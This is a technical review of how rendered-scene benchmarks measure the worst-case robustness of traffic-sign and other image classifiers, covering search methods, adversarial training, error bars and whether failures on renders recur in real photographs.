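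Besides having more parameters, the larger version adds coloured light and varying shininess. Its lower score could come from the number of parameters or from green light on red signs. Testing a version with seven parameters that includes light colour could separate the two explanations.

The number of parameters that affect the image also differs from scene to scene. If the ambient light has no saturation, it is white, and changing its hue does nothing. If the specular light has no brightness, its hue, its saturation and the shininess of the sign have no effect. A claim that one search method copes better with many dimensions should therefore be based on the parameters that visibly change the image.

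### How many test scenes are enough

Venkatesh and colleagues do not state the size of their test set. They write that they set aside one scene configuration for each of the 56 traffic signs, which suggests 56 test scenes, but some of their scores are not possible with that number. For example, the paper reports a score of 0.60, but 33 correct scenes out of 56 would give 0.59 and 34 would give 0.61. The reported scores of 0.51 and 0.53 are impossible for the same reason. The researchers may have averaged several runs of a random search, or used more scenes than the text suggests.

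If there are 56, the scores are imprecise. The best classifier in the larger version has a worst-case accuracy of 63%. The usual 95% interval, which would contain the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions with new random scenes, extends this far on either side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{56}} \approx 0.13$$

The true figure could plausibly be between 50% and 76%. To reduce the margin of error to 2 points, the benchmark would need about 2,200 scenes, or 40 for each sign.

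This formula is unreliable for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 50% to 74% here. The two methods differ more when accuracy is near 100%. For a classifier that got all 56 scenes right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from about 94% to 100%.

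Forty scenes of one sign also give less information than forty scenes of different signs, because a sign that is hard to recognise in one setting is often hard in others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for this clustering, which tripled the estimated error in one of its examples. If results for the same sign had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error with 2,240 scenes would be 4.4 points instead of 2. This applies to claims about signs in general. If the claim covers only these 56 meshes, differences between signs no longer add to the error, and testing more settings per sign is enough to reduce it.

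When two classifiers are tested on the same scenes, the difference between their scores can be measured more precisely than either score. Scenes that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only disagreements count. At around 63% accuracy, measuring the difference to within 2 points takes about 4,500 scenes per classifier if each has its own, but about 960 if they share scenes and disagree on 10% of them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends an interval for the paired difference for any claim that one method improves on another.

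Even with pairing, 56 scenes are too few to separate some classifiers. The second-best training method in the larger version scored 55%, so the two best classifiers probably got about 35 and 31 scenes right. In the most favourable case, the better one got the same 31 right and four more. But if the two were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same classifier in one test out of eight. The usual formula gives this 7-point difference a margin of just under 7 points, so it would wrongly count the result as clear. The best classifier's lead over a third method, which scored 38%, is convincing even without pairing.

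### New settings and new objects

Each class in the 2023 benchmark has a single mesh, so the benchmark can test whether a classifier recognises a familiar object in a new setting, but not whether it recognises another example of the same sign.

A benchmark with one mesh per class can't measure how much accuracy falls on new objects of the same class. For many objects this would be a serious gap. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained whole networks, average accuracy was 95% on the training objects and 83% on new objects of the same kinds, before they changed any factor. The loss would probably be smaller for traffic signs, which are far more uniform.

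A third kind of test withholds the changes from some classes during training. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the objects in only half of the classes during training, and accuracy under those changes was on average 50 points lower for the other half. A developer faces this problem when a new sign comes into force and the only available image is a flat official drawing. The 2023 benchmark doesn't test this because all 56 of its signs vary in training.

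*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) shows how to separate such effects by changing one feature of the scene, such as the objects' colours or the light, while keeping the cameras, labels and training/test split identical. Further tests used shapes and colours absent from training, and scanned household objects that each appeared only once. A sign benchmark could likewise use several meshes per class and reserve some for testing.

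### What a benchmark should publish about its scenes

- **Ranges:** the distribution of every parameter, the measurements behind it, and any links between parameters, such as distance and angle.
- **Limits:** the largest allowed change, and whether it may carry a parameter beyond its starting range.
- **Varying parameters:** their number, with constants listed separately.
- **Labels:** the accuracy of people at the extreme settings and on a sample of the failures found.
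- **Test scenes:** the exact parameter values, meshes and renderer version, so that others can recreate each image.
- **Splits:** whether the test holds back settings, meshes or whole classes.
- **Results:** the number of scenes and of distinct signs, with each classifier's result on every scene, so that later researchers can make paired comparisons.

Parts of this are already normal practice elsewhere. Sielemann and colleagues publish the randomly chosen environment and camera-effect settings for every image, and Galella and colleagues provide their meshes, parameter ranges and rendering pipeline.

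## Average and worst-case scores: how the search for failures shapes the result

A worst-case score depends on how hard the tester looks for failures, even when the test scenes and allowed changes stay the same. Venkatesh and colleagues tested one classifier with six search methods on the version of the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark that has seven scene parameters. The classifier labels 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but its worst-case accuracy was 60% with the weakest search and 27% with the strongest.

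### Why following the gradient is not enough

The obvious way to look for a failure is to start from one setting and follow the gradient towards a higher loss. This works well for pixel-level changes, where the loss usually varies smoothly and the nearest peak tends to be almost as high as the highest one.

When the camera moves, the loss is much rougher. Suppose the loss for a stop sign is 0.1 at the starting azimuth of 0 degrees, rises to 0.4 at 8 degrees and falls to 0.15 at 16. At 17 degrees the last column of red pixels between two letters disappears, the loss jumps to 3 and the classifier labels the sign "yield". A search that follows the gradient upward from 0 degrees stops at 8, because every small step from there lowers the loss. The search finds no error, even though the classifier is wrong at every angle from 17 to 24 degrees.

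A differentiable renderer doesn't solve this problem. It gives the slope of the loss at the current setting, and the slope at 8 or even 16 degrees contains no information about the jump at 17. A search can find the failure only if it also tries settings far from where it began.

### Random, grid and evolutionary search

Random search draws changes at random from the whole perturbation set, renders an image for each and keeps the one with the highest loss. Grid search does the same with evenly spaced values, so it leaves no large part of any single parameter's range untested.

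Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to follow the gradient within limits. Each step changes the current candidate δ as follows:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta L\big)$$

The number α sets the step size, and Π moves any parameter outside the perturbation set *S* to the nearest allowed value. Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss here. Venkatesh and colleagues start PGD from many random points or from every point of a grid, which makes it less likely that all the candidates get stuck.

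Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) searches for failures without using gradients. It draws a few candidates from a normal distribution, finds those with the highest loss, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them before drawing again. If failures tend to occur when the camera moves right and the light moves left, the distribution stretches towards that combination.

The alternating method of Venkatesh and colleagues, called alternating evolutionary sampling and descent (ASD), adds gradient steps to CMA. For each test scene it works like this:

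1. Start with a normal distribution over the allowed changes, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. Draw seven candidate changes from it.
3. Improve each candidate with three PGD steps.
4. Render the results and use the loss as each candidate's score. Keep the highest scores and set the others to zero.
5. Update the distribution with the remaining candidates, weighted by score.
6. Remember the change with the highest loss so far, and return to step 2 until eight rounds are complete.

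If *w*ᵢ are the scores, scaled to add up to 1, a simplified version of the update in step 5 is

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i(\delta_i-\mu)(\delta_i-\mu)^{\top}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha_{\text{cma}}\sum_i w_i(\delta_i-\mu)$$

Suppose azimuth is the only parameter, the mean is 0 degrees, and the two best candidates are at 16 and 20 degrees, with losses of 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so with α at 1 the mean moves to 18.4 degrees. The new standard deviation is large, about 18.5 degrees, because the formula measures distances from the old mean. This keeps the search moving quickly in a direction that has worked.

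### Results for one ordinary classifier

A fair comparison limits every method to the same number of evaluations. Each candidate takes one evaluation plus one for every gradient step, so ASD uses 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 evaluations per scene. Venkatesh and colleagues allowed 225 for the other methods that were practical to run.

A grid search takes far more computation. Four values for each of seven parameters require 4⁷ = 16,384 renders. Three values for each give 2,187 starting points, and six gradient steps from each point bring the total to about 15,300 evaluations. With 17 parameters, three values for each would require about 129 million renders per scene before any gradient steps. Only 15 of those parameters vary, but a grid over them still has about 14 million points, so Venkatesh and colleagues ran no grid search on the larger version.

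| Search | Evaluations per scene | Worst-case accuracy, 7 parameters | Worst-case accuracy, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 225 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| CMA | 225 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Random plus gradients | 225 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| ASD | 224 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Grid | 16,384 | 0.35 | not run |
| Grid plus gradients | about 15,300 | 0.27 | not run |

Gradients help in every pairing. They lower the score under grid search from 0.35 to 0.27 with slightly fewer evaluations, and they help random search more with 17 parameters than with seven. A few random candidates are less likely to land on a failure in a larger space, so being able to move each candidate towards a failure matters more.

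The evidence for adding CMA to the gradients is weaker. With 17 parameters, ASD beats random starts plus gradients by only 0.03. If there are 56 scenes, that is a difference of about two, which is too few to rank the two methods.

Comparing methods by number of evaluations also favours those that use gradients. Each gradient step also requires a backward pass through the network and the renderer, which usually takes longer than the evaluation itself. Random search could therefore have tried several hundred settings in the time ASD took. The extra draws might have narrowed the gap, and comparing the methods by computing time would show by how much.

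### Every score is an upper bound

All the scores in the table are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, because any failure a search finds is real, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

If failures make up a share *q* of the perturbation set, a random search with *N* draws misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With 225 draws and failures in 0.1% of the set, the search misses them 80% of the time. The chance of missing them falls to 5% only when failures make up about 1.3% of the set. So a random-search score of 0.60 mostly shows that failures are rare in 60% of the scenes.

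Venkatesh and colleagues use the grid with gradients to measure how much a search over seven parameters can lower accuracy. But three azimuth values across a 48-degree range leave wide gaps, and six gradient steps from each point can get stuck in a local optimum. The ordinary classifier's true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 0.27, and could be lower by an unknown amount.

### What training on failures achieved

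For adversarial training, Venkatesh and colleagues started from a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy and used four of the search methods, each limited to 225 evaluations per scene. For comparison, they trained another classifier on an unlimited stream of random renders. They also tried TRADES and local linearisation, two established methods for making networks robust to pixel-level changes.

They then tested the classifiers with much larger budgets, about 15,300 evaluations per scene in the smaller version and 50,000 in the larger one.

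| Training | 7 parameters, tested with grid plus gradients | 17 parameters, tested with ASD | 17 parameters, tested with random plus gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited random renders | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| TRADES | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Local linearisation | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Failures from random search | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Failures from CMA | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Failures from random plus gradients | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
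| Failures from ASD | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With seven parameters, training on failures nearly closed the gap between worst-case and ordinary accuracy, which were 89% and 93% after training. The two pixel-level methods did hardly better than no protection, which gave a worst-case accuracy of 27%.

Training on unlimited random renderings helped more than the paper's discussion suggests. In the smaller version, it raised worst-case accuracy from 0.27 to 0.45. In the larger version, the classifier trained this way scored 0.35 against 50,000 evaluations of random search plus gradients, while the ordinary classifier had scored 0.23 against only 225 evaluations. Still, a classifier that fails in more than half of the scenes is far from robust. More random images help so little because they rarely include the remaining failures. If those failures fill 0.1% of all settings, only about one in eight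 training batches of 128 random images contains one, whereas a successful search can fill the whole batch with them.

A stronger search doesn't always make better training data. ASD found more failures than CMA in the ordinary classifier, but training on either gave 0.89 with seven parameters. With 17, the result of CMA training fell to 0.38. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the larger space that CMA has to search without gradients. Their second experiment, on adversarial patches, fits this explanation. CMA had to search over 66 numbers by their formula, 64 for the contents of an 8 by 8 patch and two for its position. Training on its patches gave a worst-case accuracy of 0.05, compared with 0.60 for ASD training.

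The last two columns of the table rank the training methods differently. Under the ASD test, ASD training scores 0.63 and random starts plus gradients scores 0.55. Under the other test, both score 0.73. The ASD test is more informative because it finds more failures in every classifier with the same budget, and a weak search can hide real differences. But the ASD-trained classifier was trained against that same search, so it may have learned to resist the particular failures the search tends to find, and its score may overstate its robustness. The tie shows that ASD training does no worse under the search used to train the other classifier. Testing both classifiers with a third search that neither was trained against would settle whether the lead is real.

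### Errors close to correctly classified images

In the 2023 benchmark, a search may change the camera azimuth by up to 24 degrees. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found that much smaller changes are often enough to cause errors. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, such as furniture and vehicles, in 11 categories, and sampled the camera and light settings uniformly from fixed ranges. The training and test images came from the same ranges, so unfamiliar kinds of views could not explain the errors.

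Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and looks for a small change to the camera or light, within the training ranges, that causes an error. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. For ResNet18, a small image network, searching over camera positions found an error for 71% of the images, with an average change of 1.83%. The camera can be up to 8 units from the centre of the scene, so if the percentage refers to the full width of 16 units, the change is about 0.3 units, or about 4 degrees around an object 4 units away. Searching over the light found errors for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%.

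These percentages leave out images that the network gets wrong from the start. Multiplying ordinary accuracy by the share of the remaining images that the network still gets right after the search gives a rough worst-case accuracy over all images, as defined in the 2023 benchmark.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Errors found near correct images, camera | Errors found near correct images, light | Implied worst-case accuracy, camera |
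|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% | 22% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% | 38% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% | 9% |

Ordinary accuracy matters for interpreting the 71%. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of randomly drawn images, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings where it fails. If errors are that common and scattered, most correctly classified images will have an error nearby, and even a simple search can find it. The result shows a serious weakness in these networks, but it is weaker evidence about a sign classifier that is right 95% of the time. The sample is also modest, with 20 images per network in each of 10 repeats.

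Madan and colleagues report that gradient descent with a differentiable renderer struggled to find errors in their scenes, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues found gradients useful. The two findings are compatible because Venkatesh and colleagues always combined gradients with many starting points. The stop sign example shows why a single starting point often fails.

### Why retraining helped in one study and not in the other

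Madan and colleagues also tried training on failures, but it didn't work. They used toy data, in which each example is a list of 100 numbers. In one class all the numbers lie between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. A network trained on 100,000 examples classified more than 99% of new ones correctly, but CMA-Search found an error near every correctly classified example. When they added 20,000 of these errors to the training data and retrained the network, the search still found an error every time.

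They conclude that adding failures to the training set does not remove errors of this kind, which seems to contradict the rise from 0.27 to 0.89 on traffic signs. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

The most important difference is probably that Madan and colleagues added the failures they found to the training data only once. A network trained on a fixed set of failures can learn to handle those and develop new ones elsewhere. Venkatesh and colleagues kept searching as the classifier changed, so they could add examples of each new weakness to the training data.

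The toy problem also has 100 dimensions. Madan and colleagues found that robustness required almost a hundred times as much ordinary training data with 100 dimensions as with 20, and that even 10 million examples were too few with 500. Adding 20,000 examples is a small increase by comparison. The toy search can move anywhere within the class's range, while the traffic-sign search can change each parameter by at most 20% of its range.

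Madan and colleagues did not retrain their image networks, so their experiment doesn't show that training on failures is useless for rendered objects. Two more runs would do much to explain the difference. One would repeat the toy experiment with a new search after every round of training, and the other would train the sign classifier on a fixed set of failures.

The random starting weights used in training can also affect the result. When Madan and colleagues retrained a robust network for 20-dimensional data from different starting weights, the search succeeded against the retrained networks 99% of the time. With the original starting weights and newly drawn data, it succeeded only 8% of the time. If image classifiers vary as much, testing one trained model per method is a poor way to rank the methods.

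### Does nature search for the worst case?

The sun's angle doesn't depend on what would confuse a car, so supporters of average-case accuracy argue that a test should sample conditions as often as they occur. 3DB, a framework for testing vision systems on rendered objects, takes this approach. On this view, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy and 27% worst-case accuracy will mostly be right, and only a determined attacker could bring about the conditions behind the lower figure.

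In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added simulated fog and snow to photographs, first at random and then with a search that adjusted the pattern to cause errors. The random versions barely affected the classifiers, but the adjusted ones led to confident mistakes. Light snow with carefully chosen flakes did more damage than heavy random snow. A random test can therefore miss a serious weakness. But a worst case can also be artificial, because real snow doesn't fall in patterns chosen to fool a particular network.

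The objection is weaker for camera angle and light. A snow pattern depends on so many numbers that real weather will practically never produce the one a search has chosen. Only seven numbers describe the camera and one lamp, and cars pass signs at a great many combinations of them, so a failure that covers a noticeable share of the possible settings will occur sooner or later. If 0.01% of settings fail, a system that classifies 3,000 sign images a day encounters such a setting about once in three days, and a fleet of 1,000 cars encounters about 300 a day. The objection is stronger again with 17 parameters, which include green light that the sun never produces.

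Average-case accuracy is no easier to estimate. Venkatesh and colleagues give no measurements of how often the values of their scene parameters occur in driving, so accuracy averaged over their ranges can't be taken as average accuracy on the road.

Neither average nor worst-case accuracy shows whether failures are concentrated. Two classifiers could both be right in 99% of settings, with one failing at isolated settings spread over all the scenes and the other failing only for one sign, whenever the sun is low and to its left. The first would have a much lower worst-case accuracy, because nearly every scene contains a failure. But the second may be more dangerous, because a commuter's car could misread that sign every evening for weeks.

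It therefore helps to measure how large a failing region is, as well as whether one exists. Hamdi and Ghanem proposed a score that does this. They grow a box around a starting setting for as long as the network remains confident inside it, and score the network by how much of the space such boxes fill. By this measure, InceptionV3 was less robust than ResNet50, although its ordinary accuracy was higher. But their calculation checks only the corners of each box, so it can miss a failure in the middle, and a box in 17 dimensions has 131,072 corners. It takes less computation to draw 100 settings close to each failure that a search finds and count how many also fail.

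### Searches on newer vision-language models

The networks in these studies are small and old by current standards. Several groups have since run similar searches on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can name objects or answer questions about a picture.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched over the pose of the main object in a photograph. They built a 3D model of the object from that single photograph, turned, moved or resized it, and used a diffusion model to blend it into the original background. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched over lighting. They added three artificial lights to each photograph, set the position, brightness and radius of each light, and relit the picture with another diffusion model. Both groups used CMA because gradients are hard to pass through a diffusion model.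 The lighting search used 20 candidates in each of 200 rounds, or 4,000 evaluations per image.

Both groups also tested random changes, so their results separate the effect of the changes from the effect of the search.

| Model | What changed | Original photographs | Random changes | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Light | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Light | 93% | 67% | 51% |
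| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | Light | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Light | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Object pose | 98% | 63% | 18% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | Object pose | 96% | 64% | 19% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | Object pose | 81% | 56% | 16% |

The largest model lost the least accuracy when the light changed. Size did not help with pose, where the small and large versions of OpenCLIP scored almost the same. Pose was also much harder than the colour of the light for older networks.

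Some of the loss must come from the image editing. Building a 3D model from one photograph requires guessing what the back of the object looks like, and relighting can leave visible faults. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the pictures looked on a 4-point scale, the originals scored 3.65 and the images found by the search scored about 2.1 to 2.2. Randomly relit images also scored lower than the originals, between 2.2 and 2.6, so the accuracy under random changes isn't a pure measure of robustness to light either.

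Ruan and colleagues also tested how narrow the failures are. Their search produces a distribution of poses centred on the most harmful region. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 was right 18% of the time at the centre and 54% of the time for poses drawn at random from the distribution, compared with 63% for completely random poses. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore disappears when the object turns away from the worst pose, which supports the view that such cases are rare in practice.

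The search matters even less when it runs on one model and the test uses another. Because outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, Ruan and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to search for bad poses, then gave GPT-4o the images with questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4% on the original images to 56.3% on random poses and 50.3% on the poses found with CLIP. A search directly on GPT-4o might have found many more failures.

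The most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a spoken or written instruction. Their published robustness scores are mostly averages. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes a simulated test that moves the camera up to twice as far away, shifts it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees and turns it by 2 to 10 degrees. The test also changes the colour, direction and glare of the light. According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), the camera changes reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%, even though the test did not search for the worst view.

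In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), researchers rotated a camera around a simulated robot from −90 to 90 degrees in 5-degree steps. They trained on every third position and tested on the 24 others. Their method raised the average success rate of GR00T N1.7, a current robot model, from 28.4% to 38.4%. The same test runs could also give a worst-case score, the number of tasks that succeed from all 24 positions. An average of 38.4% could come from a robot that succeeds from nearly every angle on a few tasks, or from one that fails from at least one angle on every task.

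Ordinary training on more views can also raise the average. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a model to choose the same action for two images of the same moment taken by different cameras. Its success rate at new camera positions was 87.2%, which is 7.4 percentage points higher than with the same images unpaired. The paper did not search for bad positions, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that a search can still find renders that fool a sign classifier trained on random ones.

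Researchers have begun to apply such searches to robots. *Eva-VLA* (2025) describes a search for harmful distributions over three kinds of physical change. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses CMA to propose camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and object locations, and a repair step to correct impossible scenes. Because a robot can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next under the same conditions, the search looks for settings with a high failure rate rather than a single failure. It also compares each new setting with earlier ones that affect the model similarly, and rewards it only if its failure rate is higher than theirs. This should produce many different kinds of failure, whereas an ordinary search might return the same one repeatedly. The variety is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix.

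### Scoring rules for a scene benchmark

A benchmark should use several searches and count a scene as failed if any of them finds an error. Suppose two searches each find errors in 40 of 100 scenes, and 30 of those scenes are the same. Each search alone gives a worst-case accuracy of 60%, but together they find errors in 50 scenes, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 50%. At least one search should work without gradients, because training can flatten the loss around the starting settings, and gradients may then fail to lead to errors that still exist. At least one should be a method that no competing classifier has used in training.

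Testers should report accuracy as a curve against search budget, because a small budget can reverse the ranking of classifiers. One classifier might score 0.70 after 225 evaluations and 0.35 after 50,000, while another scores 0.62 and 0.58 at the same budgets. The tester can draw most of the curve from a single long run by recording the evaluation at which each scene first fails. The report should also give computing time alongside the number of evaluations, because calculating gradients takes extra time.

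A flat curve is a good sign but doesn't prove that the search has found everything, because a search that is stuck also stops improving. Ruan and colleagues' search stopped improving after 15 rounds, and Liu and colleagues' lighting search after 200. Restarting a search from new random points is a simple way to check whether it was stuck.

A benchmark should test several sizes of perturbation set, just as it should test several budgets. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against one kind of pixel-level change seemed to resist slight warping of the image, but its accuracy collapsed when the warping was larger. They therefore average each score over six sizes and divide it by the score of a network trained against that type of change, so that easy and hard changes count about equally. A traffic-sign benchmark could similarly allow changes of 5%, 10% and 20% of each range.

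Benchmarks should report average-case accuracy next to the curve, along with the distribution behind it. One version needs no extra rendering, because the 225 images that random search renders for each scene are already a random sample of the perturbation set. The share that the classifier gets right is its average accuracy under the allowed changes. Venkatesh and colleagues report only whether any of the 225 failed, so readers can't tell from their score of 0.60 whether the other 40% of scenes contained one failure each or a hundred.

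## Whether failures in rendered images occur in real ones

Every failure that a search finds in the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark occurs on an image that no camera took. Its importance for real signs depends on whether results on rendered images transfer to photographs. "Transfer" can mean three different things:

- Training transfer: a classifier trained on rendered images becomes more accurate on photographs.
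- Failure transfer: a classifier that mislabels a rendered scene also mislabels a photograph of the same scene.
- Ranking transfer: classifiers rank in the same order on rendered images as on photographs.

A developer who uses rendered images as extra training data only needs them to improve the model's performance on real images. An engineer looking for weaknesses before a road test needs the failures found in rendered images to occur in real ones too. A researcher comparing training methods needs the methods to rank in the same order on both kinds of image.

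Each can occur without the others, as an invented example shows. A team photographs 100 scenes with traffic signs and renders each scene with the same camera position and light. Classifier A labels 80 of the renders correctly, and classifier B labels 75. Each column of the table gives one possible set of results on the photographs.

| | Only training transfers | Only failures transfer | Only the ranking transfers |
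|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs A gets right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Photographs A gets right after training on other renders | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Photographs B gets right | 76 | 76 | 64 |
| A's 20 failures on renders that recur in photographs | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| B's 25 failures on renders that recur in photographs | 6 | 20 | 9 |

If 6 of A's 20 failures recur, this is no better than chance, because A fails on 30% of all the photographs, or about 6 in every 20. In the middle column, most failures recur but the ranking is reversed. A also fails on 12 photographs whose renders it labels correctly, while B fails on only 4. In the last column, both classifiers do worse on photographs by a similar amount, so A stays ahead, although the renders don't show which photographs they will mislabel.

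The 98.3% accuracy on GTSRB of a network trained on Synset Signset Germany is therefore evidence of training transfer only.

### Rendered light and real oranges

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) tested whether training on renders with varied lighting transfers to real images. The researchers trained one version of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. They trained two more versions with 100 added renders each, one under random lighting and the other under lighting that a search had chosen to cause errors.

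The test used 500 photographs of oranges, taken in a laboratory while a projector cast patterns of light on the fruit. The table shows the accuracy for each version, averaged over five networks.

| Training images | Ordinary CIFAR-100 test | Photographs of oranges |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | about 77% | 4.6% |
| With renders under random light | about 77% | 40.4% |
| With renders under light chosen by a search | about 77% | 65.8% |

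Random lighting accounts for more than half of the gain, and the search adds another 25 points. The renderer was simpler than the one in the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark. It treated all surfaces as matt, so it produced no glare, and it left out shadows and light that bounces between objects. The result therefore suggests that simple renders can be useful for training.

The test was very narrow, however. All 500 photographs show oranges in one laboratory, lit from a fixed range of directions. Since "orange" is always the right answer, a network could also improve its score by answering "orange" more often in unusual light. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 77%, which suggests that the networks didn't do this with ordinary photographs, but the researchers didn't check for it under the projector by photographing other fruit, such as lemons or apples. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

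The experiment doesn't test whether failures in rendered images occur in real ones either, because no photograph has a matching render. There is only one score for all 500 photographs, so it is unclear how much of the original network's failure came from the light patterns and how much from the laboratory setting.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

A direct way to test whether failures in rendered images also occur in real ones is to rebuild a rendered scene with real objects and photograph it. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) did this in *3DB* to check their software, which renders objects under changes the user chooses and records where a network fails.

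The check had five steps:

1. They made a 3D model of a real studio room and collected meshes of real objects. Some meshes came from an existing collection, and they made others by scanning objects they had bought. Their blog post on *3DB* gives the number of objects as eight.
2. They rendered the objects in the virtual room in many realistic positions and orientations, and classified the images with ResNet-18.
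3. For each object, they chose five renders that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified.
4. They put the real object in the same place in the real room, using a phone app to line it up with the render.
5. They photographed each scene and gave the photographs to the same network.

The network was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of pairs, or about 68 of 80 (ten scenes for each of eight objects). The Wilson interval is 76% to 91%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each object appears in ten scenes.

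The result is still strong evidence that, for this network and room, failures on renders also occur on photographs. Half of the renders were failures by design, so the agreement would have been about 50% if results on the renders and photographs were unrelated.

But renders can agree with photographs 85% of the time and still miss most real failures. Suppose the same rate applies to correct and incorrect renders, and a different classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 renders. Of the 50 scenes that fail as renders, about 43 would also fail as photographs. Of the 950 that pass, about 143 (15%) would fail as photographs. The renders would then reveal less than a quarter of the real failures. A test with equal numbers of successes and failures is an efficient way to check whether rendered failures are real, but a poor way to estimate how many real failures a benchmark misses.

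The object's material also seemed to matter. Leclerc and colleagues found better agreement for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as a bowl, a mug and a sandal, than for a hammer and a drill. In the first version of the paper, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) explain that they adjusted the surfaces by hand because ordinary 3D scanning can't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. Traffic signs have the advantage of a simple shape, but their retroreflective surfaces could cause similar problems.

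Matched photographs can also prevent a wrong diagnosis. Before the room experiment, Leclerc and colleagues tested the network on plain renders of each object against a white background, and compared the results with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class:

| Object | Plain renders | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
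| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |

The bowl and the mug were among the objects for which renders and matched photographs agreed best. Their low scores may therefore come from the particular bowl and mug, or from the empty background, rather than from bad rendering. An average over unmatched photographs can't separate these causes from rendering errors. Dünkel and colleagues' 2025 comparison of generated weather with real weather photographs has the same problem.

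Existing photographs can still help if a tester sorts them by the suspected cause of failure. In renders of the mug, the network seemed to do worse when the side opposite the handle was visible. According to the blog post on *3DB*, the team then checked ImageNet's photographs of mugs and found that the network also did poorly when the handle was hidden. Similarly, a tester who finds failures on rendered traffic signs under low sun could label a few hundred photographs of signs by sun position and look for the same pattern.

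### Strange poses in photographs and renders

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, worked in the other direction, from photographs to renders. Their main dataset has one mesh for each of 30 kinds of object found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They chose the 30 best of about 100 purchased meshes, requiring each to look realistic and be easy for InceptionV3 to recognise in ordinary poses. This selection should have removed many rendering problems.

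Researchers made 56 matched pairs of photographs and renders, covering 17 additional objects whose exact real counterparts they could find, such as a particular model of car. For each pair, they took a photograph from the internet, erased the object with image-editing software, and rendered a mesh in the same pose on the remaining background. InceptionV3 gave the photograph and the render the same label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%).

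Alcorn and colleagues report that most of their renders could pass for photographs when people saw each one by itself. A network can therefore respond differently to a render and a photograph even when the render looks realistic to people. The 71% isn't directly comparable with the 85% from the room experiment, because two images can get different labels that are both wrong.

They then collected 150 photographs that InceptionV3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 kinds of object, and made a matching render for each photograph. InceptionV3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked unlike typical ImageNet images, compared with about 55% of those matched to typical-looking photographs.

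The 98.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because InceptionV3 also misclassified about 97% of renders in random poses, which weren't matched to any photograph. Random poses include very distant objects, so that failure rate is probably too high to be a fair baseline for real photographs. A better baseline would come from renders matched to strange-looking photographs that the network classified correctly. The experiment included no such photographs, so it can't show how often a render fails when the real object would have been recognised.

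The 45% of real failures that disappeared in the renders is the more informative figure. Each render matched the photograph's pose and used its background, so the difference must come from something else, such as the object's surface, its exact design, the light or the image quality. A test that varies only pose would miss these failures.

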